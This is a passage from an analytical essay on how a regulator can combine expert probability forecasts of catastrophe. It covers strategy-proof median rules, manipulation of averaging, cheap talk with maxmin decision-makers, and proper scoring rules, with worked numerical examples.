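A regulator might also want an interval of fixed width, for instance three adjacent bands on a five-band scale of risk. Bhattacharya and Khare (2023), in *Strategy-proof interval-social choice correspondences over extended single-peaked domains*, study this case under a different assumption about preferences. They assume that when the interval moves along by one band, people like the change exactly when they prefer the band that enters to the band that drops out. The strategy-proof rules are then interval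 versions of Moulin's, provided that they also treat everyone alike and never choose an interval when everyone would prefer another. Without the assumption, they show, these rules may not be strategy-proof. So whether an interval rule encourages honesty depends on the experts' preferences as well as on the rule.

### What the median does and does not elicit

Strategy-proofness means that an expert does best by reporting the figure they want the panel to adopt. A common-interest expert wants the panel to adopt their credence, but an advocate wants a different figure. Suppose C believes the risk is 2% but works for a firm that sells safety equipment, and wants a programme suited to a 5% risk. C reports 5% and the median rises to 5%. This report is honest in Moulin's sense, because 5% is C's favourite outcome, but it gives the regulator a probability that C doesn't believe.

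Laraki and Varloot say explicitly that they want experts to report their preferred output. They mention that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have led to several controversies. A member with such a conflict probably prefers an output that differs from their credence, and no choice of phantoms will make that member report their credence instead.

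The median limits how far advocates can move the result. An advocate for precaution whose credence is above the median, like D or E, can't raise it. One whose credence is at or below the median can raise it only as far as the next report above it. The table shows the panel's results when A alone reports 100%, when A and B do, and when A, B and C do, while the others remain honest.

| Rule | All honest | A reports 100% | A and B report 100% | A, B and C report 100% |
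|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the range | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower end of the range | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean | 3.5% | 23.5% | 43.4% | 63% |
| Median | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Geometric average | 1.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one or two liars among the five experts, the median is still no higher than the highest honest report. Three liars, a majority, can push it anywhere they like. However, one liar is enough to raise it from 2% to 5% and so change the decision on the precaution, because D and E already want the precaution and one more high report makes a majority. If the honest reports were all far below 4%, a single liar could not change the decision.

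When experts estimate a sum of money, one of them can move the mean as far as they want. Probabilities stop at 100%, so on a panel of n experts one false report can shift the mean by at most 1/n, or 20 percentage points on a panel of five. That is still enough to cross a low threshold. If the threshold is 4%, a single report of 100% puts the mean above it on a panel of up to 24 experts, even if everyone else reports zero.

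Geometric averaging does much worse, although it gives the same result whether experts update before or after pooling. For a single event, it means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. The honest reports give about 1.4%. Moderate exaggeration affects this average less than it affects the mean, and E would have to report about 96% to raise it to 4%. But if A reports zero, the panel's average is zero, even if the other four experts think the catastrophe likely. A single report of 100% likewise makes the average 100%, and if one expert reports zero and another 100%, the average is undefined.

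Banning reports of exactly zero and 100% would not produce a stable set of reports. Under the ban, each expert could bring the geometric average to their own credence, whatever the others reported. The average cannot equal two different credences at once, so at least one expert would always have a reason to change their report.

### The mean ends up at an extreme

Averaging does lead to a stable outcome. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, work out what it is for experts who share the decision-maker's aims and differ only in their credences. In their model, a society has one unit of wealth to divide between two possible states of the world. Here x can be the amount available if the catastrophe happens and 1 − x the amount available if it doesn't. Someone who gives the catastrophe a probability q, and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth,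 maximises

q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x),

and the best choice is x = q. If society uses the mean report as its probability, the mean is also the amount it sets aside, and every expert wants the mean to equal their own credence.

With two experts, the mean is the midpoint of the range, so the outcome is the one already described for the midpoint. If C and E have credences of 2% and 10%, C reports zero and E reports 20%, so the mean is 10%. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing their own report. Chambers and colleagues show that for any two experts, the equilibrium mean is the median of the two credences and 50%.

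For n experts with credences p₁ to pₙ, the equilibrium mean is

median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n).

When the five experts are strategic, the mean settles at the middle of nine numbers, which are their credences of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10% together with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The middle number is 10%. E reports 50% and the others report zero, which gives a mean of 10%, whereas honest reports would have given 3.52%. The midpoint of the range also settled at 10%, so a regulator who switches from the midpoint to the mean to weaken E's influence gains nothing if the experts are strategic.

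Chambers and colleagues explain the formula by comparing it to racetrack betting, where the odds depend on how much money is on each horse. Each expert has the same stake and bets on whether the catastrophe will happen. If 10% of all the money is on the catastrophe, the odds imply a 10% probability. A, B, C and D think that is too high, so they bet everything against the catastrophe. E thinks it is right and is willing to put half a stake on each side. Half of one of the five stakes is 10% of the money, so the odds stay the same. In equilibrium, each expert reports the share of their stake that they would bet on the catastrophe.

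Equivalently, the equilibrium mean is the largest value y such that at least a share y of the experts have a credence of y or more. On the panel of five, E is 20% of the experts, more than enough to support a mean of 10%. On a panel of 20 where E holds 10% and the other 19 hold 1%, E is only 5% of the experts, so the mean stops at 5% even though E reports 100%. If E's credence were 4%, the mean would be 4%, although the other 19 experts agree on 1%. Chambers and colleagues note that the equilibrium violates "no veto power", a condition under which a group adopts any figure that all but one of its members share.

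These results depend on strong assumptions. The experts know one another's credences, though the planner does not, and none changes their mind because the others disagree. They have the same utility function, and wealth costs the same in both states. With only two states, the argument does not need logarithmic utility, only that each expert wants the mean to equal their own credence and likes it less the further it moves away. The assumption about what the experts know matters more. If E expected the others to be honest, E would report 42.4%. If the others then reported zero, the mean would be about 8.5%, still more than twice what it would be if everyone were honest.

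For the yes-or-no decision, strategic reporting turns each rule into a vote with a different quota. Common-interest experts who want the precaution can report 100%, and those who don't can report zero. The mean is then the share of experts who want the precaution, and the regulator takes the precaution if that share exceeds 4%. On a panel of five, one expert is enough, as under maxmin. The median requires three, and the unanimity rule with inaction as the default requires all five. The mean therefore looks like a compromise between these rules only if the experts report honestly.

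A convener could get the equilibrium result without experts lying by asking for their credences and applying Chambers and colleagues' formula directly. The fractions 1/n to (n − 1)/n are fixed numbers, so the formula is one of Moulin's strategy-proof rules, with evenly spaced phantoms. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, credit Freeman and colleagues with showing that it is the only strategy-proof rule that treats experts alike, responds continuously to their reports and is proportional. Proportional means that if every report is zero or 100%, the result is the share of experts who reported 100%. Common-interest experts would have no reason to exaggerate, and the regulator would see all five true credences. But the result would still be 10%, so making a rule strategy-proof doesn't necessarily reduce the influence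 of the most extreme expert.

### Panels that answer several questions

Averaging causes further trouble when there are more than two possible states. Chambers and colleagues give an example with three states and two experts, whose credences are (50%, 50%, 0%) and (0%, 50%, 50%). The honest mean is (25%, 50%, 25%). But each expert expects the other to put probability on the middle state, so each moves some of their own from it to the state the other gives 0%. In equilibrium they report (67%, 33%, 0%) and (0%, 33%, 67%), and the mean is one third for each state. Both experts consider this worse than the honest mean. With only two states, as when a single event either happens or doesn't, strategic reporting under the mean never leads to a result that everyone would want to change.

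The median has a different problem. Suppose three experts, F, G and H, each divide a probability of 100% among a minor, a serious and a catastrophic accident.

| | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| G | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| H | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Median of each column | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The medians add up to 50%, so they are not a probability distribution. The convener could double them all, but then each probability would also depend on reports about the other accidents, which would give experts new ways to influence it.

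Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that no rule for producing a single group opinion can at once avoid manipulation, adopt any opinion that all the experts share, and avoid making one expert a dictator. They call a rule manipulable if an expert can ever move the group's probability for some proposition towards their own by misreporting. This definition depends only on whether the opportunity exists, so they don't have to assume anything about what experts want. The theorem applies whenever the panel assigns probabilities to more than a single proposition and its negation, and also to every logical combination of the propositions it considers.

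The proof first shows that if nobody can manipulate a rule, the group's probability for a proposition can depend only on the experts' probabilities for that same proposition. By a theorem from the early 1980s, the only such rules that also respect consensus are weighted averages. But under a rule that nobody can manipulate, the group's probability must also stay the same when an expert switches to it. The mean fails this condition, because if E switched from 10% to the panel's mean of 3.52%, the mean would fall to 2.22%. The only weighted average that meets the condition gives one expert all the weight.

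This theorem doesn't apply to the range because the range isn't a single opinion. For any proposition, an expert whose probability is above the lower end can't raise that end, because someone else reported the lower figure. Similarly, an expert whose probability is below the upper end can't lower it. This remains true however many propositions there are, and the convex hull guarantees that the ends come from coherent probability functions. On panels with several questions, the range is therefore harder to manipulate than any single figure that respects consensus and isn't just one expert's. It loses this advantage once the regulator combines its ends into a single figure to make a decision.

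Many questions about disasters have ordered answers, such as the size of an eruption, and the main concern is usually whether the event will exceed some threshold. Laraki and Varloot obtain a positive result with a weaker requirement, that no expert can, by misreporting, move the group's probability of staying at or below any given threshold closer to their own. They also object to measures of disagreement that ignore the order. An expert who is sure an eruption will be the smallest size should consider a forecast of the second smallest nearly right and a forecast of the largest badly wrong, but the usual distances between probability distributions treat both errors as equal.

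One of their methods takes the median at each threshold. F, G and H put the probability of a minor accident or less at 70%, 20% and 20%, so the median is 20%. They put the probability of a serious accident or less at 90%, 90% and 30%, so the median is 90%. The panel's distribution is therefore 20% minor, 70% serious and 10% catastrophic, which adds up to 100%.

This is consistent with Dietrich and List's theorem because H can still manipulate the probability of a serious accident, which the panel puts at 70% and H at 10%. If H raises their reported probability of a minor accident to 70%, the panel's distribution becomes 70% minor, 20% serious and 10% catastrophic. This moves the probability of a serious accident towards H's view but the probability of a minor one away from it. H still can't raise the panel's 10% probability of a catastrophic accident.

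The result is identical to G's own report. Laraki and Varloot see this as the method's main drawback. Whenever the experts can be ranked from most to least optimistic at every threshold, the panel adopts one expert's opinion and loses the diversity of the rest. Laraki and Varloot's alternative uses the evenly spaced phantoms at each threshold. For F, G and H, it assigns a probability of one third to each kind of accident. This represents H's fears better, but it raises the probability of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 33%. For A to E, with the catastrophe as the top level of the scale, the first method gives C's 2% and the second gives E's 10%. Both methods protect every threshold from misreporting by common-interest experts, so a regulator has to choose between them by deciding how much influence a worried minority should have.

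## Allow for a decision-maker who expects exaggeration

So far the regulator has taken every report at face value. But a regulator who knows that E's laboratory sells safety equipment would probably read E's 10% as something lower. E can anticipate this and report 15%, and the regulator can anticipate that too, so the reported figures soon can't be read as E's actual estimates. How much the regulator can still learn depends on how far the expert's interests differ from the regulator's. If the regulator uses maxmin, it also depends on whether the expert wants more or less precaution than the regulator does.

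### What a costless message can convey

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages cost nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, when the receiver's action affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the value they observed. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they confirm the theorem and supply a correct proof.)

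Suppose a single expert advises on the scale of a safety programme. The regulator wants the scale that suits the expert's credence and, before hearing the expert's report, considers every credence from 0 to 10% equally likely. The expert wants the scale that suits a credence one percentage point higher. Each measures the harm of a wrong scale by its squared distance from the scale they want. If the regulator believed exact figures, an expert with a credence of 5% would report 6%, so the regulator has no reason to believe them.

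The regulator can still believe a rougher message. Suppose the expert says only "below 3%" or "above 3%", and the regulator responds with the average credence in that interval, 1.5% or 6.5%. An expert whose credence is exactly 3% wants the regulator to use 4%, which is halfway between the two responses, so they are indifferent between the messages. Experts with lower credences prefer 1.5% and those with higher credences prefer 6.5%, so nobody gains by lying.

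With a bias of one percentage point, the expert can send only two distinct messages. With a bias of half a point, the expert can send three, corresponding to risks of roughly 0 to 1.3%, 1.3% to 4.7% and 4.7% to 10%. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, the expert cannot convey anything. Each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so an expert who wants extra precaution is least precise when the risk is high.

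The regulator doesn't always benefit from being sceptical. If they adopted the expert's figure, they would always be one point too high, a squared error of 1. The average squared error is about 3.1 with the two rough messages and about 8.3 with no advice. *Strategic communication of narratives* (Bauch and Foerster, 2024) similarly finds that a receiver would sometimes do better to be naive. But a regulator who knows about the bias would have to commit to following advice they believe to be wrong, and this helps only if the bias is small. If the expert wanted five points more, adopting their figure would produce a squared error of 25, three times as much as ignoring them.

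### Maxmin favours bad news

*Expert-based Knowledge* (Colo, 2021) studies cheap talk between an expert and a maxmin decision-maker. The expert knows which of many probability models is the most accurate, while the decision-maker considers all of them possible. After hearing the expert's message, the decision-maker applies maxmin to the models consistent with it. If the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, a model is a probability θ between 0 and 1.

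In Colo's quadratic example, a is the scale of the programme, and ω is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The regulator's utility is

−(a − ω)² − cω

and the expert's is

−(a − ω − b)² − cω.

Here b is the expert's bias and c is the extra loss that a catastrophe causes even with the best preparation. When the probability of catastrophe is θ, the regulator wants a = θ and the expert wants a = θ + b.

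The regulator is equally well off in both states when a = (1 + c)/2. Colo calls this the precautionary action, and the probability that would justify it the cautious model. (If c is 1 or more, the catastrophe is at least as bad as the other state at every scale up to 1, and the cautious model is 100%.) If the remaining models include the cautious model, a maxmin regulator acts on it. If they are all below it, the regulator acts on the highest of them, and if they are all above it, on the lowest.

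In the earlier example, credences run from 0 to 10%. If c is at least zero, the cautious model is at least 50%, so a maxmin regulator acts on the top of the interval the expert indicates. An expert who wants the regulator to act on a figure one point above the expert's credence can now convey five intervals, each two points wide. For instance, an expert with a credence of 8% wants the regulator to act on 9%, which is halfway between the tops of the two highest intervals (8% and 10%). The regulator's caution already provides some of the extra precaution the expert wants, so the expert has less reason to exaggerate.

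An expert who wants the regulator to act on a probability one point below the expert's own cannot convey anything. Suppose the regulator acts on 5% after hearing "below 5%" and on 10% otherwise. An expert with a credence of 8% wants 7%, which is closer to 5% than to 10%, and so says "below 5%". Everyone with a credence up to 8.5% does the same. The regulator must then read the message as "below 8.5%" and act on 8.5%, but then everyone else prefers to send it too, and it no longer conveys any information. A smaller bias only slows this process, because experts just above any boundary would still rather report being below it.

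| | Expert wants one point more | Expert wants one point less |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts on the average credence | Two intervals, divided at 3%; acts on 1.5% or 6.5% | Two intervals, divided at 7%; acts on 3.5% or 8.5% |
| Regulator uses maxmin | Five intervals; acts on 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% | One interval; always acts on 10% |

In *Communicating about Confidence*, the journal version of this work, Colo (2024) finds that if a decision-maker dislikes unknown probabilities, experts can more easily communicate probabilities that are bad news but cannot communicate those that are good news, however small the conflict of interest.

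### When warnings fail too

Colo calls science consensual for the regulator if a higher probability of the worse state always makes the regulator worse off, even after they choose the best action for that probability. Otherwise, Colo calls science divided. Which term applies depends on the regulator's losses as well as the models, so experts can disagree widely about a catastrophe while science remains consensual. Science is consensual in the example with credences up to 10%.

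Science is divided if credences can run from 0 to 100% and c is zero. The regulator's expected utility with the best programme is then −θ(1 − θ), which falls as the probability of catastrophe rises to 50%. Beyond 50%, expected utility rises again because the regulator can prepare with more confidence that the programme will be needed.

Colo proves that in the divided case an expert who wants more precaution cannot convey differences between credences above the cautious model, however small the bias. Suppose the expert can say "above 60%". The regulator would then act on 60%, the lowest credence that fits the message, and would act on 50% after hearing the alternative. An expert whose credence is 56% prefers 60% to 50%, so they give the same warning. Once the regulator allows for this, the warning means at most "above 55%". Experts with still lower credences then give it too, and this continues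 until the warning has no more effect than saying nothing. An expert who believes the risk is 90% then gets the programme that suits 50%.

The cautious model can be much lower than 50%. Suppose a regulator who prepares at scale a, from 0 to 1, loses a² if there is no catastrophe and 100(1 − a)² if there is one. Being wholly unprepared is then 100 times as bad as preparing fully for nothing. The two losses are equal when a is about 0.91, which is the best scale if the probability of catastrophe is about 9%. Warnings above 9% would then fail if the expert wanted even slightly more precaution than the regulator. But this assumes that full preparation removes all the harm. If the harm that remains is at least as large as the loss from preparing fully for nothing, science is consensual and warnings get through. This is probably usual for catastrophes, in which case maxmin mostly puts reassuring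 reports at risk of failing.

Colo illustrates the two cases with COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, decision-makers could not rule out a virus so deadly that it would be the worst case whatever policy they chose, and even experts who recommended drastic restrictions had influence. Later, many decision-makers thought excessive restrictions could be worse than a well-managed epidemic, and the strictest advice lost influence. This fits the theory, but Colo doesn't test the theory against other explanations, such as fatigue or better data.

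The theorem also assumes that the regulator considers only the worst case, which may not hold. Colo extends the model to a version of the Hurwicz rule and shows that, in the divided example, high credences become indistinguishable once the weight on the worst case is large enough. A larger bias lowers the weight needed. A regulator who gives the worst case less weight may still learn from a high report.

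The theorem also assumes that the expert's credence could be any number in a continuous range. Suppose instead that there are only three models, which put the risk at 2%, 5% and 10%. An expert who wants the regulator to act as if the risk were one percentage point lower can then report honestly, even to a maxmin regulator. If the 5% model is right, the expert wants the regulator to act on 4%, which is closer to 5% than to 2%. Bauch and Foerster study a finite set of interpretations of public data and prove that full disclosure is possible when the bias is small enough. They note that Colo's main theorems don't carry over to their setting.

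### Ambiguity that helps communication

Kellner and Le Quement (2017), in *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that ambiguity can improve communication. In their model, the expert creates the ambiguity deliberately. Suppose the expert wants to convey a credence between 0 and 7.5% and has two code words, A and B. The expert draws a ball from an urn with unknown proportions of red and blue balls. If the ball is red, A means a credence below 6% and B means one above 6%. If the ball is blue, the meanings are swapped.

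The regulator doesn't see the ball, so either word could have either meaning, with unknown probabilities. A maxmin regulator chooses the scale at which both meanings would be equally bad, which is the scale that suits a credence of 4.5%. Without the code, the regulator would have acted on the average, 3.75%. The code therefore brings the regulator's choice closer to what an expert who wants more precaution would choose, so that expert has less reason to exaggerate and can convey more precise intervals. The regulator gains more from the extra information than it loses by responding less well to each interval, provided that the ambiguity is small and that some communication was possible without it.

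This is consistent with Colo's results because the mechanism is the same. Worst-case reasoning moves the regulator in one direction, and communication improves if the expert wants to move the regulator in that direction too. In Kellner and Le Quement's model, the expert designs the ambiguity to have this effect. In Colo's model, the ambiguity is about the world, and the regulator's losses determine the direction, which may not be the one the expert wants.

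In *Modes of ambiguous communication*, Kellner and Le Quement consider a choice between two actions when the prior probabilities are ambiguous. They find that a little ambiguity can make influential communication possible where it would otherwise be impossible. With a lot of ambiguity, however, a yes-or-no recommendation may not be enough to guide even a regulator who shares the expert's preferences, and the expert then needs a third message for inconclusive evidence.

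Conveners should be cautious about relying on any of this. Kellner and Le Quement's code works only if the regulator responds to each message in a way that the regulator would have rejected beforehand. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) treats a maxmin receiver as an extreme case and describes that assumption as unrealistically powerful.

### What discounting costs sincere experts

In these models, an expert's bias needn't come from money or ideology. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, consider a well-meaning climate expert who advises many countries at once. Each country weighs the benefit of its own emissions against the damage it will suffer itself, while the expert counts the damage to everyone. Under mild conditions, communication fails completely if

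E[φ] ≤ nφ_min,

where n is the number of countries, φ measures how severely the damage affects each one, E[φ] is what they expect it to be, and φ_min is its lowest possible value.

For example, suppose severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, so that countries expect 5.5. With six countries, even the lowest severity adds up to 6 across all of them. The expert would therefore want each country to believe that severity is above 5.5, whatever the truth. So no country has reason to believe an alarming report. Wider uncertainty makes the condition harder to meet. If severity could be anywhere from 1 to 100, it would require at least 51 countries.

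Colo and Pommey believe that climate experts tell the truth, but that audiences ignore them because they expect exaggeration, so the experts "speak into the wind". They cite laboratory and survey experiments by Lupia in which perceived expertise and perceived differences of interest were enough to predict a source's credibility. They also show that even when an expert values accuracy, full disclosure is not an equilibrium if the expert gives any weight to the consequences. But they acknowledge that reputation can support credibility, and their model leaves out evidence that the audience could check for itself.

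Discounting experts' reports limits what advocates can achieve, but it also limits sincere experts who send the same messages. Suppose E sincerely believes the risk is 10%, but a regulator who acts on average credences thinks E wants a programme suited to a risk one percentage point higher than E's credence. E's warning then leads only to a programme suited to a 6.5% risk. If the regulator thinks E wants at least 2.5 points more, the programme suits a 5% risk whatever E reports. Now suppose A sincerely believes the risk is 0.1%, but a maxmin regulator thinks A wants slightly less precaution than A's credence warrants. The regulator then acts on 10%, as if A had said nothing.

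If the regulator were certain that an expert shared its interests, the expert could report an exact credence and the regulator could believe it. Colo's model assumes that the regulator knows the expert's bias, but real regulators usually have to guess it. A wrong guess can therefore prevent an honest expert from being believed, and the expert cannot correct it just by insisting on their honesty, because an advocate would do the same.

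### From one expert to a panel

Crawford and Sobel, Colo, Kellner and Le Quement, and Bauch and Foerster all study a single expert. Colo and Pommey's model also has one expert, but with a large audience. They argue that it suits a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose members can coordinate what they say. They describe the theory of several experts as mixed. In Battaglini's work, experts who report simultaneously generally reveal everything they know, but in Krishna and Morgan's, experts who report in turn reveal only part of it.

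Simultaneous reports may therefore help a convener, but comparing them exposes a lie only if the experts have much the same information. On a panel about a catastrophe, A may report 0.1% and E 10% because they sincerely disagree.

*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models a group of experts whose convener averages their reports without trying to correct for bias. Each expert privately knows one part of the evidence, and everyone knows which way the others lean. Experts therefore exaggerate both to move the average and to offset the exaggeration they expect from others.

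A and E escalated in the same way under the midpoint rule, until A could go no lower than zero. Rausser and colleagues show that only limits on the permitted reports can stop this escalation. In equilibrium, every expert, with at most one exception, has some chance of hitting a limit. An expert who hits a limit sends the same report for many different opinions, so even a regulator who knew everyone's bias could not fully work out what that expert believes. If the limits are equally far away on both sides, experts with extreme biases do worst. If only the lower limit matters, the expert with the strongest upward bias does best. Panels on rare catastrophes are closer to the second case, which fits Chambers and colleagues' result for the mean.

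Rausser and colleagues' main real-world example is LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. It was the trimmed mean of large banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Allegations that banks had manipulated it led to huge settlements. The banks had a financial stake in the result, as an advocate on a panel might, and trimming evidently didn't remove the temptation to misreport.

None of these models covers a maxmin regulator who discounts the reports of a whole panel. The single-expert results show that suspicion can destroy the value of a report, but other experts' reports might restore some of it. A record of past forecasts might also help. Valsecchi (2023), in *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias*, models an expert who forecasts in two periods and whose first outcome is revealed before the second forecast. Concern for reputation moderates the expert's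 exaggeration in the first period, but in the last period the expert announces forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs. An expert forecasting a catastrophe is in much the same position as Valsecchi's expert in the last period if nobody will observe the outcome in time.

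## Check whether the forecasts can ever be scored

If the convener will learn whether the catastrophe happened, it can pay the experts for accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, an expert who cares only about the payment expects to earn the most by reporting their credence, so the convener doesn't have to guess anyone's bias. This works well for forecasts of tomorrow's weather, but several things can go wrong with forecasts of a catastrophe, and only some of them can be fixed.

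### How a proper scoring rule works

Some payments for accuracy reward dishonesty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers paying a weather forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Under this rule, E, whose credence is 10%, would have an expected payment of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 for reporting it honestly and 0.9 for reporting zero. Anyone with a credence below 50% would maximize their expected payment by reporting zero.

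The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error. An expert who reports r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. At a credence of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p. The honest report is therefore the single best one, and any other report adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty.

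The logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. These numbers are never positive, and higher is better. Reporting r with a credence of p costs

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

in expectation, which is also zero only when r = p. An expert who reports zero for an event that then happens has an infinitely bad score.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti favoured scoring forecasts over betting on them because a bettor has an opponent. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives the example of a bookmaker who thinks an event has a 50% probability but is confident that the gambler thinks 75%. The bookmaker announces 70% so that the gambler will buy at an inflated price. A forecaster who faces only a scoring rule has nobody to outwit, but an expert whose report also influences policy once again has a reason to report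 strategically.

Every proper scoring rule for a single event has the same structure. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, use a formula for the expected cost of overstating a credence. For a smooth rule, it is

∫ (t − p) λ(t) dt, from t = p to t = r,

where λ(t) is a weight that the designer chooses for each probability t. The cost always grows as the report moves further from the credence. The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere, and the logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 26 at a probability of 4%. A convener can therefore make errors more expensive in the region that matters for the decision.

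### Small lies can change policy

An expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 10% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0081 and their expected logarithmic score by about 0.07. If the convener charged $10,000 times the Brier penalty, the lie would cost the expert $81 on average. The table shows the penalties for this lie and several from earlier examples.

| False report | Credence | Report | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
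|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold exaggeration | 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| B, to get the precaution under maxmin | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0020 | 0.035 |
| C, to raise the median | 2% | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| E, to raise the midpoint | 10% | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
| Engineer, to lower the range | 6% | 0.01% | 0.0036 | 0.326 |
| E's wild exaggeration | 10% | 90% | 0.6400 | 1.758 |

At $10,000 per unit of Brier penalty, reporting 90% would cost E $6,400, which might well deter E. Reporting 5% would cost B only $20, although it also changes the policy under maxmin. The Brier score measures error in percentage points, so it barely penalizes a lie of a few points, even though such a lie is enough to change a decision that depends on whether a risk is above 4%.

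The logarithmic score is much harsher on the engineer than on B, because a report near zero risks an enormous penalty if the event happens. It therefore deters experts who want inaction more strongly than it deters those who want precaution. However, the two columns are in different units, and a convener could make either score harsher by multiplying it by a larger sum.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

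How large the sum must be depends on what the expert gains by lying. Suppose the regulator scales a safety programme to the expert's report, and the expert gains b for each unit by which the reported probability rises. The convener charges k times the Brier penalty, and q is the chance that the expert ever has to pay. The expert chooses r to maximise

br − qk[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Raising the report slightly brings in b per unit and costs 2qk(r − p) per unit. The two are equal when

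r = p + b/(2kq),

so that is the best report, unless it exceeds 100%, in which case the expert reports 100%.

If k is $10,000 and b is $2,000, an expert gains $20 for each percentage point they add to their forecast. When payment is certain, the expert adds 10 points, so B reports 10.5% and E reports 20%. The expert adds 20 points when q is 0.5 and 100 points when q is 0.1, so at 0.1 every expert reports 100%. An expert with an equal stake in a smaller programme would subtract 10 points even if payment were certain, so any of the five panelists would report 0%.

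Long delays have much the same effect as a low q. At a discount rate of 5%, a penalty of $10,000 due in 75 years is worth about $260 today. A gain of 50 cents per percentage point would then shift the report by about ten points.

A yes-or-no decision can require far larger penalties. On a panel of A, B and C with a maxmin regulator, B can secure the precaution by falsely reporting just over 4%. If k is $10,000, the false report costs B about $12. If B stood to gain $1 million from the precaution, k would have to be about $816 million to deter the lie. If the catastrophe then happened, even an honest B would owe about $808 million, which is more than any expert could pay.

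Another approach is to cancel out the expert's stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so would like to predict rain. Boutilier's compensation rule adds a payment to whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so that the total works like a proper score.

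In B's case, the regulator could pay B $1 million whenever it doesn't take the precaution. B would then gain the same from either decision, so even a small Brier penalty would make honest reporting B's best choice. The regulator could pay the $1 million immediately, because the payment depends only on the decision. But it couldn't apply the Brier penalty until it knew whether the catastrophe had happened, and without that penalty B would be indifferent between honesty and lying.

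The regulator also has to know how much B stands to gain. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who is unsure of the expert's interests generally can't guarantee truthful reports, but can limit how far the expert will misreport. The limits are tighter if the combined score penalises errors most heavily near the probabilities at which the decision changes. The regulator might be able to find out the size of a supply contract, but for an advocate who acts from conviction, it would have to put a monetary value on the conviction.

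Very large payments can also distort reports. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, find that experts who value every extra dollar equally will report their credences under a scoring rule, even if the event itself would affect their wealth. Experts who value extra dollars less as they get richer may misreport even if they have no other stake in the event, but in that case the distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero. A convener therefore needs small payments to avoid this distortion but large ones to outweigh an advocate's interest in the decision.

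### Payments that stop when the catastrophe happens

So far q has been the same whether or not the catastrophe happens. After human extinction, there would be nobody to pay or be paid. If the expert pays a penalty only when the catastrophe doesn't occur, the expected penalty is (1 − p)r². An expert without outside stakes then does best to report zero, whatever their credence. The logarithmic score gives the same result, because the only score the expert could receive is ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0.

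Seidenfeld and colleagues consider forecasts that the convener scores only if some condition holds, and otherwise calls off. Under a Brier score with this rule, an expert does best to report the probability of the event given that condition. Here the condition is that the catastrophe doesn't happen. The probability of a catastrophe given that there is none is zero, so the expert does best to report zero, however likely they think a catastrophe is.

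An expert with an outside stake of b per unit of reported probability maximises

br − k(1 − p)r²,

and the best report is

r = b/(2k(1 − p)).

Suppose k is $10,000 and b is $2,000. A, whose credence is 0.1%, reports about 10.0%, and E, whose credence is 10%, reports about 11.1%. Their credences differ by a factor of 100, but their reports are nearly the same because they depend almost entirely on b. If A's stake were 10% larger than E's, A would report about 11.0%. So even a regulator who knew the formula would need to know each expert's stake very precisely to recover their credences.

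Most catastrophes would leave people to settle the score. After a reactor accident or a pandemic that killed millions, universities and courts would probably still exist. The payment might be less certain, however, and money might be worth more or less to the expert than before. Let v be the value of a dollar of promised payment if the catastrophe happens, relative to its value if it doesn't, including the chance that anyone pays. The expected penalty is then proportional to

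vp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

and the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = v × p/(1 − p).

The expert therefore reports odds that are v times their true odds. If E's true probability is 10%, E reports 5.3% when v is 0.5 and 1.1% when v is 0.1. If the catastrophe would ruin E, so that each dollar would matter twice as much, v is 2 and E reports about 18%. Schervish and colleagues mention a related problem in which a forecaster's preferred forecast depends on which of two currencies the score is paid in, because the exchange rate varies with the state of the world.

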